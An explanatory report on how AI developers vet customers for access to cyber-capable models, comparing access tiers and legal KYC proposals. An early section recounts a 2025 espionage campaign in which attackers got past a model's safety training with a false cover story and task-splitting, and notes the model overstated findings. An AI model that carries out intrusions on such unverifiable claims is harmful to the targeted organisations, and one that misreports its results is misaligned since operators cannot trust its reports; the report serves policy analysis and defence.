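# Identity checks and customer vetting for access to cyber-capable AI models

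## Why developers ask who is using a cyber-capable model

Developers of cyber-capable AI models use identity checks and customer vetting to decide who may use the models for security work that could equally serve an attack. Some current models can find a flaw in software and write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, block much of this work for the general public and allow more of it for customers who pass a check. A requirement to pass a check before a model will do a given kind of work is called a gate. A scheme that gives checked security workers fewer restrictions is called an access programme, and both companies built up such programmes during 2026. People disagree about whether the checks keep out attackers who will lie, borrow a name or steal an account, and about how much they burden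 the independent researchers and small defenders who have to go through them.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

An espionage operation that predates these programmes shows the problem they address. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025. The operation ran through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets a model carry out programming tasks largely on its own. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. The human operators picked the targets and approved the important steps, while the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The model sometimes overstated its findings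 or reported credentials that did not work.

Anthropic trains Claude to avoid harmful behaviour, so the attackers used a cover story to get round that training. They claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and presented the intrusions as defensive testing. In a shorter announcement under the same title, Anthropic said instead that the attackers told Claude it was an employee of such a firm. In both versions, the only support for the story was text that the attackers had typed. They also divided the attack into small tasks, each of which looked legitimate in isolation. Their software did not reveal their intent either, because it consisted overwhelmingly of open-source tools for penetration testing, which is the authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses.

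The activity was sustained enough that Anthropic eventually detected it. Over the next ten days the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, but some of the intrusions had already succeeded.

All of this comes from Anthropic, which ran the service and could see only the part of the operation that passed through Claude. Anthropic did not explain in either account of the operation how the group had obtained its logins, so the case does not show whether checking the account holders would have stopped it. The case does support the narrower conclusion that the text of a request can include claims about who is asking and whether the target's owner has consented, but cannot prove them.

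### Dual-use requests

A dual-use request can serve defence or attack, depending on who makes it and which system it targets. Suppose two users ask a model, in the same words, to find out whether an intruder could get past the login page of a hospital's patient portal, and to demonstrate any weakness. One works for a testing firm and has a signed agreement with the hospital that names the portal and the test dates. The other found the portal on the web and wants the patient records. The same answer would help both equally, and the request doesn't show whether there is a contract, whether the hospital consented or how the user will use the findings. Asking for an explanation first would not help much, since the intruder can write one as convincing as the tester's.

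OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which announced the company's first access programme, gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user could use the results to patch the code or to break in. The word "my" implies that the user owns the code, but nothing in the request proves it.

A long run of requests gives a developer evidence about a user's intent, and in 2025 sustained activity exposed GTG-1002. But that evidence arrived only after the damage had begun. It is also ambiguous, because an authorised tester working through a large client's network produces long runs of scans and exploits too. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that the risk depends on the user, the signals of trust around that user and the level of access, as well as on the model. This conclusion leads to checking users before granting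 them access.

### The default safeguards, and what a gate changes in them

Several layers of protection apply to users who have not passed any check. Developers train the model to refuse some requests, such as a request to steal credentials. Classifiers, separate automated systems that look for signs of misuse, can block a request even if the model would have complied. Monitoring use over time lets staff investigate and ban accounts.

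Before its autumn changes, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divided the blocked work into two categories. Prohibited use, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, has little or no defensive purpose. High-risk dual use, such as exploiting a vulnerability or building offensive tools, often has one. Anthropic relaxed the blocks on dual-use work for customers who passed its check, but prohibited uses such as ransomware stayed blocked for everyone.

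How much vetted access lets a user do depends on which safeguards it removes. OpenAI's access programme, Daybreak, has a lower tier called Blue and a higher one called Red. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often OpenAI's models completed requests for advanced offensive work, such as bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5 per cent. With Blue access, which removed the system-level screening, the figure rose only to 2.0 per cent, because the model's own training still led it to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and reserves for Red, completed 95.0 per cent. OpenAI wrote the test and filled it with hard cases, so the low figures do not represent a defender's ordinary work. They do show that, for the most dangerous work, vetting controls access to what is in effect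 a different model.

Developers continue to monitor customers after giving them access. By default, Anthropic requires members of its programme to let it retain their data. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains that this lets the company watch for misuse and detect bad actors. OpenAI warned in April that it may know less about the user, their environment and their purpose when customers reach its models through another company's platform.

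A developer can also avoid some of the problem by not letting users direct the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the greatest risk as coming from direct access, where a malicious user can try to steer the model. A product that returns only a suggested patch or a security alert carries much less risk. Such a product suits a hospital that wants its own code repaired, but it is little use to a penetration tester, who has to show that a break-in works.

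### Four questions a gate may ask

Identity proofing establishes that a person is who they say they are, usually with an official document and a live photograph. If the tester applies to an access programme and her face matches her passport, the developer knows her name but not whether she works for the firm she mentions.

Business verification establishes that an organisation legally exists and that the applicant may act for it. An entry in a company register is good evidence of this, but not of what the firm does, because a company can be registered without having any clients.

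Once a developer has identified an applicant, it has to judge whether the applicant has a legitimate need for access and can be trusted with it. This is vetting in the strict sense. Published research, accreditations and client references all help, but they don't show that a particular use is authorized. For example, a firm with an excellent record still has no right to break into the systems of a hospital that hasn't hired it.

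Only a system's owner can say whether a particular test is authorised, and the developer normally has no dealings with the owner. The question also arises again with every target, whereas a developer can check a name, a registration and a record once, at enrolment. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* currently asks some applicants to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This confirmation is still only the applicant's word, but it is more credible than GTG-1002's cover story because it comes from an identified organisation that could lose its access. OpenAI's help page for Daybreak has a similar rule, which counts dual-use work as abuse if the user acts "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization".

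The developers treat confirming an applicant's identity and granting access as separate decisions. Even when Anthropic has no doubt about an organisation's identity, it may refuse access because of the organisation's work, the customers it ultimately serves, or the risk that others could divert the capability. OpenAI warns individual applicants that completing identity verification does not guarantee approval.

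Banks have long combined such checks under the name know-your-customer (KYC), a duty to identify customers, assess their risk and monitor how they use the service. In April, OpenAI said it wanted to replace manual decisions with automated checks against clear, objective criteria, such as "strong KYC and identity verification". Passports and company numbers are easy to check automatically, but they reveal the least about what an applicant intends to do. Purpose and authorisation matter more for the hospital's safety, but to assess them the developer has to rely on judgement or the applicant's word.

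### Two kinds of error, and three ways past the check

Vetting can fail by admitting an applicant who should have been refused (false acceptance) or by refusing one who should have been admitted (false rejection). Better evidence could reduce both errors, but with the same evidence, a developer can usually reduce one only by increasing the other. For example, requiring two years of published work keeps out more impostors but also more capable newcomers.

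Developers can notice wrongful rejections more easily than wrongful acceptances. A rejected researcher can appeal or complain in public, and Anthropic has said it expects to decline some eligible applications by mistake. An impostor who is accepted keeps quiet, so the developer learns of the error only if someone discovers the misuse. A small number of known wrongful acceptances is therefore weak evidence that the vetting works.

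Wrongly rejecting an applicant matters beyond that applicant because developers' choices now affect who can defend themselves with the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a new centre of power in the industry. OpenAI is uneasy about this role. Its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*). But any restriction on access favours some applicants over others, and admitting more of them only changes how much.

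The harm from admitting an attacker or excluding a defender depends on the capability gap, meaning how much better a gated model is than the best model an excluded user can obtain. If the gap is small, either error does little harm. Anthropic did not expect its lead to last. It predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and that they could release them without safeguards against misuse.

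While the gap is wide, an attacker has reason to target the check rather than the model. One way is to use a shell company, which is legally registered but does little or no real business. Because the registration is genuine, the company can pass business verification while its beneficial owner, the person who actually owns or controls it, stays hidden. Another way is to use a false or borrowed identity. The documents may be forged, or a real person may lend the attacker their own passport and face, so the photograph matches.

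Account compromise is the use of a legitimate customer's account or key by someone not entitled to it. Stricter vetting at enrolment does not prevent this, because the customer is real and told the truth, and the intruder gains access only later. The remaining defences are account security and monitoring, and both companies now attach account-security conditions to access.

### From the first programme to the tiers of autumn 2026

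In April 2026, OpenAI planned to open access to thousands of verified individuals, while Anthropic was giving its strongest model to a few dozen organisations. By the autumn, both offered tiered access, with stricter checks for each higher level of permission.

- **5 February:** OpenAI started a pilot of Trusted Access for Cyber, its first access programme, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex.
- **7 April:** Anthropic announced Project Glasswing and withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, a decision that Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported on the same day. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google and Microsoft among the launch partners and mentions over 40 further organisations.
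- **14 April:** OpenAI enlarged its programme and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for customers in the highest tiers.
- **May:** OpenAI launched Daybreak, by the dating in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026).
- **2 June:** Anthropic extended Glasswing from about 50 partners to about 150 more.
- **9 June:** Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with cybersecurity requests diverted to an older model, and released the same model with some safeguards removed as Mythos 5, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported.
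- **10 August:** OpenAI divided Daybreak into Blue and Red.
- **21 August:** Anthropic put Mythos 5 behind its code-scanning product, Claude Security, and promised a larger verification programme.
- **6 October:** That programme arrived with three tiers, which Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) opened to applications from security professionals.
- **5 November:** OpenAI introduced a further specialised model in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, with training meant to keep it within the scope that researchers set.

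## What the access programmes require of applicants

As of early December 2026, security workers can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program or OpenAI's Daybreak without an invitation, although both companies keep their most permissive tiers for organisations. The developer can check some of an applicant's evidence against an outside source, such as a passport or a company register. The rest is attestation, meaning that the developer accepts the applicant's formal statement that something is true. An impostor can sign the same attestation as an honest firm, so the value of a requirement depends heavily on whether the developer can check the evidence.

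### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic tells customers that they don't need the programme for everyday secure development, because its general models will review code, patch known issues and sort through security alerts. The programme is for people whose work the models' safeguards block. Until 6 October it had one level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three levels, all of which include Mythos, the company's most capable class of model for cybersecurity.

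The lowest level, Defense Access, covers incident response, malware analysis, designing attack-detection systems, and sorting and confirming reported vulnerabilities. Organisations can apply, as can individuals such as independent researchers, open-source maintainers, and bug bounty hunters, who earn money from software makers by reporting valid flaws. An individual needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Every applicant describes their security work and how they will use Claude. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. It sets no default limit on the number of users in an approved organisation, but an individual's approval covers only that person.

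Organisations seeking Defense Access must attest that they use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof besides a password, and that they replace API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a string of characters that lets a customer's software use the model, and anyone who copies it can use the model too. From 15 December, sign-in must also resist phishing, as a hardware security key does by working only with the genuine site, and Anthropic will stop allowing static or long-lived keys. It recommends Workload Identity Federation instead, in which a program presents proof of identity from the system it runs on and receives a temporary credential.

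Red Team Access permits authorised penetration tests, the imitation of known attackers, and the development of exploits and other offensive tools. Only organisations can apply, and an approved organisation can give access to at most 75 people. The evidence required depends on the kind of applicant. In-house red teams, which attack their own employer's systems to test them, must show that the employer runs a real security programme. Acceptable evidence includes a current certificate under a recognised security standard, the cybersecurity section of an annual report, or a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least 12 months. The team must also name its leader, give its approximate size and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must supply one proof of skill, such as members' professional certifications, published research or a redacted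 test report. Government red teams must meet the same requirements, except for the proof of a security programme.

An established testing firm needs less paperwork. It can apply with any one of four credentials in its own name:

- authority to assign numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws
- a recent credit in that catalogue for finding a flaw
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams
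- a testing accreditation, such as the one from the industry body CREST

Some of these credentials are much stronger evidence than others. An accreditation means that an outside body has assessed the firm, while a single catalogue credit shows only that the firm found a flaw. Anthropic does not promise to approve a firm that has one of these credentials.

A smaller firm with none of these credentials must have a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, at least two testers with offensive-security certifications, and a document from client work in the past 12 months. The registration requirement excludes newly formed companies but doesn't show that a firm has traded since it registered, which the client document helps to show. Anthropic asks for links that it can check independently, such as a certification directory, and warns that a LinkedIn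 profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The client document is harder to confirm because the firm may redact the client's name and anything else confidential.

Applicants for Red Team Access must also attest to more controls: phishing-resistant sign-in, accounts on the company's own domain, devices that the organisation controls, limits on outbound network traffic, and background checks. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand is currently slowing reviews. Applicants who already qualify for a lower tier receive that access while they wait, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

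Specialized Access covers authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfer infrastructure, as well as research into the most severe techniques. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects most operators to use Defense Access. An applicant must show that it has authority to test such systems and must list the work it cannot do under Red Team Access. It must also attest to the Red Team controls, single sign-on (which puts staff logins under central control) and managed devices with malware protection. No more than 25 people can use the access.

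Anthropic reviews every application for this top tier "in collaboration with the US government" and sets no target time. It does not say which agency takes part or whether the government can veto an applicant. The government had already affected access to these models by other means. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists an earlier announcement that the company had restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, with the government's approval, after export controls were lifted.

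### OpenAI's Blue and Red

Daybreak Blue covers much the same work as Defense Access, including code review, malware analysis, incident response and checking that patches work. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. In August, OpenAI said both tiers were available to approved individuals and organisations. It now accepts applications for Red only from organisations, although some individuals may have access as an exception.

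Individual applicants to Blue must have a paid OpenAI plan, the Advanced Account Security setting turned on and at least one hardware security key before they can begin identity verification. The setting requires two secure sign-in methods and prevents support staff from resetting the login. The key must be a physical device whose secret can't be copied to another machine, so a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. When the applicant registers the key, it sends signed information about its model so that OpenAI can confirm the key qualifies. OpenAI first set a deadline of 1 September for this requirement, and later gave existing members until 1 October.

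Applicants must be at least 18. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, which OpenAI attributes to its current identity-verification and eligibility requirements. If verification fails, applicants may get another attempt, but support staff cannot override the result or explain the checks behind it.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different route for organisations. An administrator submits an intake form. Persona, an identity-verification company, then contacts the organisation to complete a "Know Your Business" check, the counterpart of KYC for companies. After that, OpenAI runs its own eligibility and suitability checks and decides separately on Blue and Red. It may ask about the organisation's security capabilities and planned defensive work. It considers risk, intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen the wider security ecosystem, and it warns that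 buying a contract does not guarantee access. Its guidance has no list of accepted credentials like Anthropic's, so a testing firm cannot tell in advance whether its accreditation would be enough.

Approval alone does not change how the models respond. An owner of the organisation has to switch Daybreak on for particular API projects, which are compartments with their own keys, or for particular staff roles. OpenAI does not allow it in an organisation's default project. People who sign in to Codex, the company's programming tool, through ChatGPT must also turn on a setting before making a request. These steps limit how many people and programs work with weaker safeguards, and so how much an intruder could do with one stolen key.

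The effect of each tier also depends on the model. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Blue users face the same safeguards as the general public, and only Red relaxes them. Individuals cannot apply for Red, so most independent researchers cannot get reduced refusals on OpenAI's newest general models. Anthropic's lowest tier does include its newest Mythos model, but it does not cover exploit development.

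Organisations with Red can use the older GPT-5.6-Cyber, but they need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's strongest security model. OpenAI also verifies their security setup and, by default, accepts API requests to the model only from network addresses on an approved list. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reported that the company would start with a small number of approved customers because of concern that the model could greatly increase the power of cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

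OpenAI's earlier identity check was simpler. From April 2025, it asked organisations to become "verified" before they could use some advanced models through its API. Someone from the organisation presented a government identity document, and each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. The check linked a real person to an account but did not examine the organisation's security work. Daybreak has its own intake process, and its onboarding rules do not list the older verification as a prerequisite or a substitute.

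The table compares the routes as they stand in early December 2026.

| Route | Who may apply | Main evidence | Security conditions | User limit | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID; registration details for organisations; description of work | For organisations, multi-factor sign-in and weekly key replacement, both stricter from 15 December | None by default; individual access covers one person | Two days |
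| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Identity and business details; credentials or records of testing work | Phishing-resistant sign-in, company accounts and devices, network controls, background checks | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems | Identity and business details; authority to test; need beyond Red Team Access; review with the US government | Red Team controls, single sign-on, managed devices with malware protection | 25 | None set |
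| OpenAI, Blue for individuals | Adults in supported regions | Identity verification | Advanced Account Security and a hardware key | The applicant | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Blue for organisations | Organisations | Business verification; suitability review | Access switched on by project or role | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Red | Organisations | Business verification; separate eligibility decision | As for Blue, with single sign-on | Not stated | Not stated |
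| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Organisations with Red | Separate approval for the model | As for Red, with approved network addresses by default | Not stated | Not stated |

### What the developers check and what they accept on trust

Anthropic and OpenAI both check an individual's identity themselves or through a contractor, but they know much less about the people inside an approved organisation. Anthropic verifies the person who applies, but it asks an in-house red team only for the team's name, its leader and a rough headcount. For the other users, it relies on the employer's attestation that it carries out background checks. OpenAI also uses a company-level intake for organisations, which may replace individual identity checks. This is a reasonable way to divide the work because employers usually know their staff, but it means the companies' information about each user is only as reliable as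 the organisation.

Registration numbers and Persona's review are used to verify the business, and the developer or its contractor can check them against records. Anthropic also asks for an email address on the organisation's domain where one exists, and an administrator must submit the application. Both requirements add some evidence that the applicant belongs to the organisation, but neither proves that its management has approved the application.

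The tiers differ most in the evidence they require of need and trustworthiness. For Defense Access, Anthropic relies largely on the applicant's own description of the work. For Red Team Access, it asks for accreditations, certifications and published findings, most of which it can look up. These are good evidence of skill and of a public record, which an impostor would need time to build. They are weaker evidence of good intentions, since a skilled tester can also misuse the model. OpenAI's suitability checks address the same question, but the company does not explain what they involve.

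The programmes still rely almost entirely on applicants' own word that they are authorised to carry out a particular test. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm their authorisation, but its list for commercial testing firms omits even this, although those firms' work is breaking into other people's systems. A smaller firm's statement of work can show that a past client gave permission, but not that the next client has. Specialized Access goes further by requiring applicants to show that they have authority to test the type of system in question.

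OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes how OpenAI asked two models to try an exploit against a named live server. GPT-5.5 with the ordinary level of trusted access offered a defensive check instead. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for more strongly verified customers, built the attack workflow and tried it successfully on a local test system. The request contained no evidence of who owned the server. GPT-5.5-Cyber's compliance in effect depended on OpenAI's earlier decision about the customer and on the customer's promise to stay within the law.

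The security conditions protect against account compromise by making it more likely that the person using the access is still the one the developer approved. They do not cover any of the four questions about the applicant. Anthropic mostly takes organisations at their word that they meet the conditions, although its software enforces some of the rules on keys. OpenAI uses a technical check to confirm an individual applicant's hardware key. In May it let organisations attest to phishing-resistant sign-in instead, so a freelance researcher faced a stricter check on this point than an employee of a large company. OpenAI does verify the setup of organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber.

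### Controls after admission

The programmes rely heavily on customers' promises, so developers need a way to detect when those promises are broken. Anthropic does this mainly by retaining data as a condition of membership, for 30 days by default with Mythos models. Organisations that already have an exemption can keep using the models for internal work without any retention. Anthropic is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will automatically monitor prompts and responses stored in the customer's own infrastructure. This would help organisations that cannot let sensitive data leave their control, such as a hospital whose test results include patient records.

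OpenAI handles data retention separately from admission. Joining Daybreak does not change a customer's existing terms or grant zero retention, which the customer has to request. API projects that use GPT-6 Cyber without retention generally need an extra arrangement called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI lists monitoring among its controls in any case, and some requests are still blocked or refused after approval, even under Red.

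Both companies limit how far access can spread inside a customer. Under Anthropic's two higher tiers, an organisation can add only members of the team named in its application. Every administrator counts towards the limit, and if the organisation exceeds it, all of its workspaces lose access until it removes enough people. On Anthropic's developer console, Red Team and Specialized users must already turn API keys off, which is stricter than the weekly replacement they attest to. Until 15 December, Defense users there can keep keys that expire within seven days, but after that they must give them up too. Shorter-lived credentials reduce the time in which a thief can use them, though they do not prevent theft.

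Work for clients needs separate permission. An approved customer of Anthropic may secure its own systems and take part in bug bounties, but it must apply again for each service or product that it offers to others. Anthropic accepts two kinds:

- **Managed service:** the firm's staff operate Claude, and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed.
- **Constrained product:** clients use a defensive tool that runs Claude in the background, but they cannot direct the model or see its raw output.

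A company officer has to sign off on either kind of application, and decisions take about a week. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let clients prompt the model freely. It can remove a firm that serves clients without approval. So a penetration-testing firm that gets Red Team Access still has to pass a second review before it can use that access on the hospital's portal, and the hospital cannot apply on its behalf.

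OpenAI forbids any client use under ordinary Daybreak access and directs firms that want it to its Cyber Partner Program. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that the program started in June and let participating security vendors put GPT-5.5 with trusted access into their own products and services. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced an expansion in August. Under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules for managed services, the partner's trained staff operate the model and the customer receives the outcome. These rules target resellers, which sell others the use of model access they have obtained. The rules depend on approved firms keeping clients away from the model, and the developer can only partly observe whether they do.

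Customers can also reach the models through cloud platforms run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies sell access to Claude, but Anthropic decides whom to approve. The customer links its cloud account to an Anthropic account and runs a command that proves it administers the account. On one of Google's platforms it must also switch on data sharing with Anthropic. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, which Anthropic's programme normally requires, so only organisations with a retention exemption can use the programme there. OpenAI also sells Daybreak through Bedrock and decides who gets access. The linking steps partly address a concern OpenAI raised in April that a developer knows less about customers who arrive through another company's platform.

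Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. Individuals in Daybreak can lose their approval if they switch off the required account security, and must then verify their identity again and reapply. OpenAI also corrected a technical issue in its own verification process, then removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their owners to reapply. The episode shows that an approval can be unreliable even when the applicant has told the truth, though OpenAI did not say how many accounts were affected or whether the fault had admitted people who should have failed.

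All these controls operate on the developer's side. *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, who called the two Daybreak tiers a good first step but argued that restrictions in the model were never the main defence. In his view, customers have to watch what the model can reach in their own networks and contain the damage when something goes wrong. OpenAI similarly recommends that customers run security work in isolated environments, define which systems are in scope, and let an automatic reviewer assess actions that need extra permissions. A dishonest customer could ignore these recommendations, which a careful one would follow without being asked.

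### Chosen partners and open application

The programmes grew out of two different ideas about who should have access first. In April, Anthropic itself chose most of the users of Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026) justified the selection on the grounds that the partners' systems make up a very large part of the software that attackers can target anywhere. A flaw fixed by one partner therefore protects many people who will never apply to an access programme. Anthropic also wanted to give these defenders time, which it described in August as a window to fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors.

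Anthropic presented the restriction as temporary. In June, it said that general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Until then, it planned to add more infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. A small group is also easier to supervise. But a capable firm outside the group has no published standard to meet, so it cannot show that the developer was wrong to leave it out.

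In May, OpenAI said that access should broaden as identity checks, limits on approved use and monitoring improved. In August, it said that wide access for defenders was crucial, despite the added risk from models with fewer safeguards, because attackers would soon use such capabilities at scale. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described the programme as a more open but still carefully gated alternative to Mythos.

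The two arguments depend partly on where the dangerous flaws are. If most of them are in widely shared software, a few dozen well-chosen partners can do a great deal to protect everyone. But a hospital may also have software of its own, mistakes in its settings, or patches it hasn't installed. Apple or Microsoft cannot fix those, so the hospital's own staff or contractors need good tools. Both kinds of flaw exist, which is a reason to combine the approaches, and the companies have done so.

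Before October, Anthropic let security teams apply for reduced safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. That month it also opened Mythos to applicants, and it is moving Glasswing members into Specialized Access. OpenAI takes applications for Blue and Red but admits only a small number of customers to GPT-6 Cyber. In May it similarly limited the GPT-5.5-Cyber preview to defenders of critical infrastructure. It approaches vendors for its partner programme only if it considers their plans a good fit. Customers of both companies now normally get access by applying, but the companies closely control who gets the most permissive access.

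Anthropic, which began with chosen partners, now publishes more detailed criteria than OpenAI. A small testing firm can see from Anthropic's list which four things to gather. OpenAI said in April that it wanted clear, objective criteria in place of manual decisions, but its current guidance gives only broad factors and leaves the rest to its reviewers. Detailed criteria are fairer to honest applicants, who can see what they lack and contest a mistake. Impostors can also use them to prepare, which is a good reason to prefer evidence that the developer can confirm with someone other than the applicant.

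## Proposals to make customer checks a legal duty

Anthropic and OpenAI write the rules of their access programmes themselves and can change them at will. Another developer with an equally capable model could choose not to check anyone. A legal duty would bind every company it covered, and a government could penalise those that ignored it. The proposals for such a duty borrow heavily from banking, where the law has required KYC checks for decades. Some would require checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power, usually to train a model. Others cover people who use a model that someone else has trained, as the access programmes do.

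### What KYC requires of a bank

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes the US banking rules as a model for a similar scheme for AI. Suppose the firm that tests the hospital's patient portal opens a business account. The bank has to identify the firm and its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who has substantial control over the company or who owns or controls at least 25 per cent of it. The bank also assesses the risk that the customer will launder money or finance terrorism, and investigates high-risk customers more closely. Once the account is open, the bank monitors it and reports suspicious activity to the government.

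The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, enforces these duties, but shell companies have made that difficult. From January 2024, a new rule required companies registered in the United States to tell FinCEN who controls them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the country. An AI developer checking who owns a US applicant therefore could not rely on a complete federal record.

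The duties had little effect until regulators enforced them. Few institutions filed the required reports between 1972 and 1985. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reporting, but also to more evasion. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split larger sums across several accounts or days. This practice, known as structuring, is now a crime. GTG-1002 split up its attack in a similar way.

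Compliance is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide, though those sums cover much more than checking new customers. Banks benefit from decades of cooperation between governments. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets common standards, and 166 national intelligence units share information about suspicious money. An AI scheme would have to either build an equivalent system or operate without one.

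### Checks on customers who rent computing power

In 2023, US cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting their advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim saw this as a gap in export controls, because a company that could not buy the chips could still use them over the internet. They opposed a complete ban on such rentals because a seller can't take back an exported chip, but a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time. They wanted the government to use that advantage, which first required knowing who the customers were.

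Egan and Heim's scheme would apply only above a threshold, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations in a customer's project. A cloud company can calculate this from its bills, since it charges for each chip by the hour. They suggested starting at about the level needed to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models at the time. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so the checks would have affected only a handful of customers, all of whom could afford the checks. The company would also watch customers approaching the threshold and check them before they reached it.

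The checks closely follow the banking list. A customer would provide proof of incorporation and name its directors, senior managers and board members. For key staff and beneficial owners, the cloud company would collect dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers. It would compare the information with official registers and ask what the computing power was for. If the customer planned to rent the power on to others, the company would investigate them too. It would then monitor use in broad terms, for example to see whether a customer was training a model after saying it only wanted to run one.

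Under Egan and Heim's proposal, the government would define high-risk profiles, and cloud companies would report customers who matched them. Warning signs might include appearing on a US sanctions or export blacklist, unclear funding, or a request for far more computing power than current leading models need. Egan and Heim expected some customers to divide a large project among several accounts or cloud companies to avoid being reported, much as people split bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. Each company would have to recognise when several accounts belonged to the same customer, and companies would need to share information to catch customers who used more than one of them.

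This scheme would do little about someone who misuses a finished model, because it covers the computing power used to train models but not the computing power used to answer requests. The intruder who asks Claude to break into the hospital's portal never rents a training cluster, so no cloud company would check them. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some less advanced models could already help with targeted cyberattacks, and they leave that risk to other safeguards. Their scheme is more relevant to a group that wants to train a powerful model without safeguards.

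In January 2024, the US Commerce Department published a similar draft rule. It would have required US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, and to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. Each company would also have had to make sure that foreign resellers of its services ran identification programmes, and to drop any reseller that did not. The company would still have depended on its resellers to do the checks honestly.

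Commerce had not finalised the draft by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that was the basis for its provisions on AI training. The provisions on identifying customers were based on a separate order, which Trump had signed in January 2021. The US has since introduced customer checks as conditions on chip export licences.

### Export licences and the November 2026 rule

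In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that the administration still applied many of the same know-your-customer requirements in practice, country by country or case by case.

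Under a January 2026 rule, the US government relies on foreign buyers of certain chips to check their own customers. The rule allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls, to consider licences it would previously have expected to refuse, for certain Nvidia and AMD chips bound for China. Under the text in the Federal Register (2026), the final recipient must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must describe those procedures to BIS and, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, list any intended remote users in certain countries, including Belarus, China and Cuba.

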